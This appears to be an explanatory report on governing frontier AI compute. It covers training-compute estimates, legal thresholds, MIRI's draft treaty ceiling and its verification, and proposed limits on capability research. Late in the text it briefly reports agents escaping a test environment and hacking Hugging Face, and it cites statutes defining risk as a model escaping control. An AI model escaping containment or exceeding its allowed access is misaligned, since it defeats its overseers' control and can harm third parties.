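# Instruments for governing frontier AI compute: caps, access rules and benefit sharing

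## Compute, policy goals and three kinds of instrument

Compute governance is the use of computing power ("compute") to govern artificial intelligence. Governments practise it when they restrict the export of advanced chips, require companies to report very large training projects, or pay for supercomputers that university researchers can use. Developers train the most capable AI models by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and gradually changing those numbers until the network performs well. At the frontier, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working for months. Compute governance relies on this need for chips, which cannot be copied almost for free as data and algorithms can.

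Compute also tracks capability fairly well, at least for general-purpose models. Researchers have found that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as developers add compute and data, a pattern described by scaling laws. Developers have responded by using much more compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) estimates that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Chips improved far more slowly. Computation per dollar doubled every two to two and a half years, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which accounts for a factor of somewhere between 40 and 90 over 13 years. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips, and few companies can afford to keep doing that.

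### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit, the FLOP, measures an amount of work rather than a speed. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

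training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula includes only the active parameters.

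A cruder method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak rate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry association of AI developers, accepts either method but generally prefers the formula because it is more precise. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training, or 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. At that rate the 70-billion-parameter model would take some 73,000 chip-days, or a little over a week on 10,000 chips. Real runs take longer because chips operate well below their peak rate, so the chip-day method overstates the compute unless the calculation corrects for idle capacity.

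What a compute count leaves out matters as much as the formula. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude operations that developers repeat only to save memory and compute used on experimental versions that they later discard. A company can therefore use far more compute developing a model than the official figure includes. This convention suits a rule about finished models but would suit a limit on a company's total research effort much less well.

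### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of AI hardware. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits, a power connection and a lot of land. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can deny others their use, and a chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. It also comes from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre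 graphics processors.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with nuclear technology, where export controls have worked for decades, if imperfectly. Each controlled dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

The other inputs to AI do worse on these tests. A published algorithm is almost impossible to recall; the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Skilled people are hard to measure, and their civil liberties limit how far a government can control them. A trained model is a file that a thief or a careless employee can spread.

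None of the four properties is absolute. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds one still does not know what it is running. Training might also spread across many smaller sites. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they also distinguish counting the chips in a building from counting the operations used to train a model. A law can classify models by training compute without controlling any chips. A regulator can still use the chip count to check whether a cluster could have carried out a given training run, and so whether the developer's declared figure is plausible.

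### What each kind of instrument fixes

An instrument is something a policymaker can set directly. The ones in this field fall into three kinds, according to what they pin down.

A cap limits the amount of compute used in a single training run, by one company, or across a country or the whole world over a year. These forms constrain developers differently. A limit of 10^26 FLOP per run lets developers do as many runs of that size as they can pay for. A yearly total of 10^27 FLOP would permit ten runs of that size or a single run ten times as large.

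An access rule determines who may acquire compute. Export controls restrict access by country. Belfield proposes restricting it by conduct, so that only developers that submit to oversight would be allowed to accumulate the chips for a frontier training run. Such rules do not necessarily limit total compute, because approved buyers with enough money can keep doubling theirs every six months.

Benefit sharing determines who gains. A government or company may give away computing time, open a model to users who could not otherwise afford it, or pay money. Sharing alone does not limit the size of training runs or who conducts them. The best form of sharing is unsettled. Sastry and colleagues discuss reserving part of existing computing capacity for poorer countries at subsidised prices, because new data centres there would take years to build, but they note that many economists prefer cash to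 transfers in kind.

A pure ceiling on compute leaves its allocation to buyers' ability to pay. The clearest example is the simplest scheme that Sastry and colleagues consider, a legal limit on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. This would slow the growth of compute, but it would also raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to pay. The government would have no say over who gets the chips, beyond pricing some people out.

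Some policies belong to two kinds. Free computing time for a university, for example, changes both who can train models and who gains from them. The classification is useful for sorting the settings within a policy but not much use for labelling whole programmes.

### Ceilings and thresholds

Most compute figures in current law are thresholds, which are amounts of compute that trigger duties. A developer that accepts those duties may exceed the threshold by any amount, whereas nobody may exceed a ceiling. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as a number of operations. The European Union, California and New York have all legislated thresholds, but none has capped the size of a training run.

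Under the EU AI Act's provision in the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact. Developers of models below the threshold must provide documentation and comply with copyright law. Exceeding the threshold is not itself an offence, but it brings further duties. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, these developers must also assess risks, have testers attack the model to find dangerous behaviour, secure it against intrusion and report serious incidents. The Commission has had powers to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect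 AI models, block market access*, describes these as powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. California's law of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping the main run just below it and doing the rest of the training afterwards. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic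 risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's original statute, the RAISE Act, took a different form, and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the 10^26 figure, the inclusion of later training and the revenue threshold. The two states' laws differ in details such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, though both shorten it to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), a bill tracker's record, shows that the governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not cover companies that only use or host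 other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary.

The 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below all three thresholds. Its developer would have to train it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion to reach the EU threshold. Digital Magazin reports that the Austrian regulator puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

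Thresholds go out of date quickly. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues counted three or four existing systems above 10^25. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's mechanism is weaker. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and the legislature decides. An outdated ceiling is more serious than an outdated threshold, because it stops people from doing things, while the threshold mostly creates paperwork by imposing frontier duties on models that are no longer at the frontier. However,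 a government that wants to hold development back may intend its ceiling to become more restrictive every year, and would then see an automatic update as a defect.

The line between a threshold and a ceiling can blur. Belfield describes a possible path from notifying the government of a large training run, to submitting a risk assessment, to waiting for the regulator's approval. At the last step, training runs above the threshold need a license. If the regulator refuses every application, the threshold has become a ceiling, even if the statute doesn't call it one. All of these rules are limited because the number of operations is an imperfect proxy for danger.

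### The goals in play

Six goals come up repeatedly in proposals to govern compute, and their supporters do not always say which one they have in mind.

Limiting catastrophic risk is the goal that the American state laws define most exactly. Both define such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Slowing development is a separate goal, though it is often a means of limiting catastrophic risk. Regulators can reduce risk through testing and security without slowing progress, and some people want a slower pace for reasons other than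 preventing disasters, such as giving society time to adapt. Sastry and colleagues list these reasons alongside the very high opportunity cost of delay.

A competing goal is national advantage, which means slowing rival countries and helping domestic companies move faster. Heim and colleagues describe American export controls as an attempt to undercut Chinese access to leading AI, and point out that the United States and the EU were each putting about $50 billion into their own chip industries.

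Wider participation means that more people and institutions can build and study advanced AI, including academics, start-ups and poorer countries. Fair distribution concerns how the proceeds are shared. Either goal can be met without the other. A country could receive a generous yearly payment from AI profits without training a single model, or have a national supercomputer whose benefits all go to a few firms. Revenue is money for the public treasury, which a government might raise by selling rights to compute or taxing its use. It can pay for distribution, but the government may spend it on other things.

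These goals can conflict. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who would prefer chips to stay in countries whose governments are strong enough to prevent misuse and smuggling. This may be a sensible precaution, but because state capacity tends to rise with wealth, it would deny compute mainly to poor countries and widen the gap that a participation policy tries to close.

### Tinbergen's rule

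Economists met the same difficulty in national economic policy, where one central bank or finance ministry had to manage employment, prices and foreign trade together. In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the rule that reaching n independent targets takes at least n independent instruments. A target is a numerical goal, such as revenue of $5 billion a year.

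The rule follows from the algebra of simultaneous equations. Each target gives an equation, in which the combined effects of all the instruments must equal the desired value, and each instrument gives an unknown. With fewer unknowns than equations, there is generally no solution. Only independent instruments and targets count. Two instruments that always move the targets in the same proportions count as one, and a target that follows automatically from another does not need its own instrument. The rule requires "at least" as many instruments as targets because an instrument may be too weak to reach its target or may run into a legal limit first.

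Take a government with one instrument, a cap on the size of training runs, and two targets. It wants the largest run allowed to be 10^26 FLOP, on grounds of safety, and it wants revenue of $5 billion a year. It auctions a fixed number of licences, each good for one run up to the cap. Developers bid more when the cap is higher, because a larger run yields a more valuable model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the bids add up to

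revenue = $1 billion × √(cap ÷ 10^25 FLOP).

With the cap at 10^26, revenue is about $3.2 billion. To collect $5 billion, the government would have to raise the cap to 2.5 × 10^26, which is 2.5 times the level it considers safe. Once it sets the cap for safety, the bidders determine the revenue, which would match the $5 billion target only by chance.

A levy on sales of the trained models would solve the problem. The government leaves the cap where safety requires it and adjusts the levy until total revenue reaches the target. It has to allow for lower bids from developers who expect to pay the levy, so it must choose the two settings with an eye on each other, but it can now hit both figures. (The rule has less force where a target is only a minimum. A government content with any sum above $3 billion would have had no need of the levy.)

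Sastry and colleagues discuss a production quota for chips. Producers sometimes welcome limits on output because scarcity raises prices, so a quota could in theory both slow AI and win chipmakers' support by increasing their profits. But the level of output that slows AI to the desired pace may not be the level that suits chipmakers. Sastry and colleagues think profits would more likely fall, since the industry is so concentrated that it already has considerable power over its prices.

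One institution can hold several instruments. Sastry and colleagues also sketch a "compute reserve", a public body that would buy most or all of the newest AI chips and control how quickly they reach the market. In one illustration, it fills half of each order and holds back the other half for at least six months. Such a body would have two instruments, since it could set how much compute reaches the market and, separately, who may buy it. It could not set the price independently while selling to the highest bidders among the approved buyers, because the quantity on offer would determine what they pay. To control the price as well, the reserve would have to sell below the market rate and decide which approved buyers go without. This rationing would give more power to the officials who run the reserve, and Sastry and colleagues already worry that they would have too much.

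## A treaty ceiling on training runs: the MIRI draft agreement

No government has yet capped the size of a training run, so the most detailed example of a ceiling is a draft treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, released it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on arms control precedents. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

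The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates inspections and adjusts the limits. The MIRI draft agreement expects nearly all other countries to join eventually.

### The limits on training

The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP and in effect requires a license for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run in that range must report it beforehand, show the technical body all its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors may refuse. Developers need no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

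The ceiling is low. A run that just reaches it would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's companion post on the choice of numbers, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would use more than six times the limit. To comply, its developer would have to cut the training data from 15 trillion tokens to about 2.4 trillion. California's threshold for a frontier model is a hundred times MIRI's ceiling.

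A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is any further training of a model after its initial run. All new training of models that predate the agreement counts as post-training. People could go on using those models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them are available for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them, but the drafters argue that a treaty can prevent large modifications. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the post-training limit would allow its users to add up to a fortieth of that in one run. The definitions leave open whether several runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but they would not see smaller ones.

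The technical body may also grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempted project might be allowed to exceed the ceiling under supervision, or be presumed approved below it. The head of the technical body decides what is safe, and either the United States or China can veto the decision.

### How the cluster limit supports the ceiling

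Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations, so the draft requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and to house it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The number 16 comes from a calculation about time. An H100's peak rate is 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips achieve half of that (50 per cent utilisation), 16 of them perform

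16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second.

At that rate, the largest unregistered cluster would take about two weeks to reach the monitored band, at 10^22 FLOP, and about four years to reach the ceiling, at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic. It runs twice as fast on the same chips, and the draft agreement counts every 8-bit operation in full.

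The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes, using 16-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. Its last column gives the stage at which Scher and colleagues expect governments to have found clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.4 minutes | 5.6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
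| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 234 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Year 2 |

This schedule is slower than the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

The cluster limit does much less to prevent violations of the post-training limit. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about five months, or two and a half months with 8-bit arithmetic. Someone could plausibly run a small cluster for that long without attracting attention, and could start from an already released powerful model.

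Registration alone achieves little at the other end of the table, where a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the ceiling in an afternoon. Inspectors therefore need to know how its chips are being used as well as where they are.

### Checking compliance

The first task is to find the chips. Scher and colleagues would combine compulsory reporting with sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with people who build data centres. They think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. MIRI acknowledges that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

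The middle of this range is the most worrying. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would break the ceiling in a little over three weeks, and governments cannot rely on sales records to find all such clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, and production would halt wherever they could not do so.

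After locating a cluster, inspectors must confirm that nobody is using it for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. Another method relies on slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference (running a finished model) does, so an operator whose chips have only slow connections can serve customers but cannot carry out a large training run. If inspectors still cannot tell how a cluster is being used, its owner must switch it off.

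Chips that report on their own use would make monitoring less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat. Until then, the draft relies on people monitoring in person.

A country suspected of hosting a secret site could face a "challenge inspection" and would have to open the site within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on other sources of information, including each side's intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who would receive legal protection and asylum.

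Proven violations would first bring sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises countries to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, including hardware in countries that never signed. A country may withdraw with a year's notice, but must first hand over or disable its large clusters. These provisions are based on the belief that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. Governments that consider the danger smaller or more distant would have little reason to accept them.

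### Why the line is below the frontier

MIRI argues for a limit below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025 because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It does not claim that models trained with 10^24 FLOP are dangerous, and it thinks that even the much larger 2025 models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

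A regulator could not derive a safe compute limit from scaling laws alone. The regulator would also need to know how performance on the training task relates to dangerous abilities, and algorithms and data would have to stop improving, because the laws assume that both stay fixed. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But developers can measure capabilities only once a model exists, which might be too late, whereas they can estimate compute before training begins.

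MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some of the abilities it fears, noting that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It expects a delay of one or two years before any such agreement takes effect, during which better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable than one today. The low figure leaves some room for that improvement.

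MIRI acknowledges that a ceiling set too low would give up valuable uses of AI and be harder to police, because a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000. It gives these drawbacks little weight compared with the danger of setting the ceiling too high. That ranking makes sense if too high a ceiling means extinction and too low a ceiling means lost income and slower medical progress. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, and the argument from ignorance does not by itself justify choosing 10^24 FLOP over, say, 10^25. MIRI calls its numbers a best guess and invites negotiators to change them.

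Arms control has some precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But MIRI's draft lets countries keep AI models that already exceed its limit and forbids them to build new ones of the same size, which makes the old models more valuable.

### Two other treaty designs

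Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global compute cap in 2023, two years before MIRI's draft. Their treaty sets two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show they were following safety rules. Above 10^24 FLOP, countries would prohibit the development and use of AI systems. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit. The treaty is much shorter than MIRI's and leaves most of its enforcement to later negotiation. For example, it requires countries to report large concentrations of advanced hardware but doesn't define "large".

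The main dispute about this design concerns an exception for a joint international laboratory, which the treaty text does not mention. In a companion policy paper, Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would develop models above 10^24 FLOP on behalf of its member countries. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks.) *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, found similar institutions in several other plans. The appeal is that a joint laboratory could pool talent and money, study how to control powerful systems, give countries a reason to join, and replace a race with a single project.

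Opponents answer that an exemption undermines the reason for having a cap, because if nobody knows how to build a system safely, neither does an international laboratory. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects and will resent the consortium's monopoly. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be disastrous, the consortium should not exceed it either. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that trusts a single group with something everybody else must avoid.

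The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from competitors cutting corners, a single careful project removes much of it. MIRI instead attributes the danger to a gap in scientific understanding, which moving the work to another institution would not close. Its draft has no consortium during the halt, and mentions a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later. Tolga Bilge's plan, which Scholefield and colleagues also describe, offers a compromise. It reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbids everyone, including the laboratory, to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This caps the laboratory's training runs, although somebody still has to justify the higher limit.

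Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. It would set a compute threshold above which developers must submit to audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. Developers could exceed the threshold unless an institute ordered a pause. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold's level, and the best way to calculate it, to further research.

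A conditional treaty would interfere less with developers whose models turn out to be safe, but it depends on tests that can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Scholefield and colleagues report that testing is still immature, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that scores well may or may not be able to help a real attacker. The treaty therefore has to assign the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe before they continue, most large runs might be stopped under today's methods, and the threshold would work much like MIRI's ceiling. If the institutes must show that it is dangerous, development would usually go ahead.

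### Algorithmic progress and other ways round the ceiling

All compute ceilings weaken as algorithms improve. A simple way to express this is

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency,

where efficiency starts at 1 on the day governments choose the limit. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, so that developers need a third as much compute annually to reach a given level of capability. At that pace, a 10^24 FLOP run would be worth 3 × 10^24 after one year, 9 × 10^24 after two and 2.7 × 10^25 after three. A treaty that took two years to negotiate would therefore open with a ceiling nine times looser, in effect, than the one its drafters had in mind. In late 2025 MIRI added that newer data suggested a much faster trend, but gave no figure, so these numbers may be too low.

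One remedy is to lower the ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the figures immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days unless the executive council agreed to it. To offset a threefold annual gain, however, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^22 in a little over four years. The cluster limit would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable.

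Averages also hide sudden jumps in efficiency. The same 2024 research estimated that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A regulator might not learn of the next such invention until someone had used it.

The draft therefore restricts research as well. The ceiling limits the training compute in the formula, and the research ban tries to keep efficiency near its starting value. The ban would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Developers in the monitored band could use only techniques from an approved list, so inspectors might notice if someone tried to use a discovery from banned research.

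Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider it feasible here because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work. This would be a heavy imposition on scientists, and Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with common hardware might still develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. If AI systems learn to do the research, tracking human experts will reveal even less. MIRI notes that OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

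Developers could also get around the limits through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one to obtain some of its ability with less compute. Since the draft keeps existing models in use, a developer could ask one of them for millions of worked solutions and train a smaller model on them. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the operations spent on writing those solutions would apparently not count. Inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the approved list covers methods of generating data, but they would see nothing of smaller runs. Lower thresholds would help only a little, because the compute-intensive learning has already taken place in the older model.

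Reinforcement learning fits the ceiling better, because the draft counts it as training and applies the 10^23 limit when it is used on existing models. It is hard to know whether that limit is tight enough. MIRI says post-training compute has a much less certain effect on performance than compute in the initial run, so even an accurate count may be a poor measure of the ability gained.

Inference-time compute is a harder problem. Some models solve more difficult problems when they generate long chains of reasoning before answering, a method that OpenAI introduced commercially with its o-series. This doesn't adjust the model's parameters, so the compute it uses doesn't count toward a training limit. The research ban extends to new inference techniques, and the technical body would test whether new ways of prompting had made old models more capable, but a ceiling on training cannot prevent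 somebody from running a permitted model on more chips for longer.

The drafters left inference largely free because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that an agreement reached after developers had trained dangerous models would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive and might not work. This warning has since become more important. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Hacking a company is different from inventing better AI, but it is a harm that an already trained model can do. Each year of delay also adds to the models that the agreement would let people keep.

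### What the ceiling leaves undecided about access and distribution

MIRI's ceiling applies to each training run separately, so a rich company could seek approval for a hundred models just below the ceiling while a university without chips trained none. Limits on how a company divides its compute, or a total cap with tradable permits, would affect the company and the university quite differently.

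The draft's access rules depend on whether a country is a member, not on who the developer is. AI chips could normally be sold to member countries but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous consent, because a country could build factories and then withdraw. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the draft mentions that members might ban this too. The right to own and use chips is meant to persuade countries to join, an idea that Chips for Peace develops into a fuller bargain.

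The draft gives the United States and China most of the discretion among its members. Inspectors from either country can refuse any training run in the monitored band, wherever it takes place, and no other country has a vote on the council that settles disputes. A government trying to build its own AI industry might reasonably fear that safety inspections would also protect the two leaders from competition.

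Companies that had already trained models above 10^24 FLOP would gain the most commercially. Nobody could lawfully build a new general-purpose rival of that scale, so these companies could earn a scarcity rent. Freely downloadable models would limit what they could charge, and the rent would be largest for the closed models that were furthest ahead when the agreement began. The draft has no auction, levy or fund to collect this rent. Its preamble, following the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, expresses hope for shared benefits, but no article sets an amount or names a recipient. Miotti and Wasil include an article on distribution, but it commits governments only to collaborate in good faith.

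Under the draft agreement, chip owners could keep their chips in monitored buildings and use them for permitted work, and governments might buy chips from owners who preferred to sell. The executive council could also limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. This limit would probably raise prices in the same way as the production quota that Sastry and colleagues considered.

### Where governments stand

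Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, so their plan begins with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. It introduces the ceiling only after several stages.

Other governments have since asked for a much milder form of international oversight. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the following day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc,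 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa. The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

The leaders want companies to test advanced models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also propose that United Nations members explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres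 welcomed the initiative and urged member states to explore the idea, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

The statement sets no ceiling on training runs. It is not binding, gives no figures for its thresholds and, as The Straits Times observed, does not directly call for a slowdown. Its thresholds concern capabilities, a measure MIRI would prefer in principle but thinks governments cannot apply before training. The statement is closer to the conditional treaty, since both rely on testing and outside evaluation, but it gives no international body the power to order a pause.

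On 20 September, ahead of a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, senior US and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. The pledge is separate from the draft agreement and commits neither country to a limit on training. Scher and colleagues think that one country acting alone would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

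## Limits on the share of compute that companies spend on capability research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The following week, the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI progress, responded with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which proposes measures the country could adopt alone, without waiting for a treaty. These would regulate how companies divide their compute, but not how much they own. Lifland and colleagues call the proposals tentative, having worked them out in about a week.

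Their main worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. They are confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile at a stage they call Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. They disagree about how much good such limits would do now. Team members' median forecasts for Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

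### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

One proposal would require a company to devote at least, say, 70 per cent of its compute to serving customers (external inference) and at least 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, which includes training stronger models, testing new algorithms and running the AI systems that help with both. As a stopgap, Lifland and colleagues suggest raising the inference minimum to 100 per cent, which would stop all capability research.

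The safety minimum is harder to police. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, so an auditor would struggle to tell whether it came from safety or capability research. Lifland and colleagues would largely avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the research done under the safety allocation. A company that used the allocation to build better models would pay for all of the work but have to share the results with its competitors. Publication could also help outsiders spot flagrant misuse.

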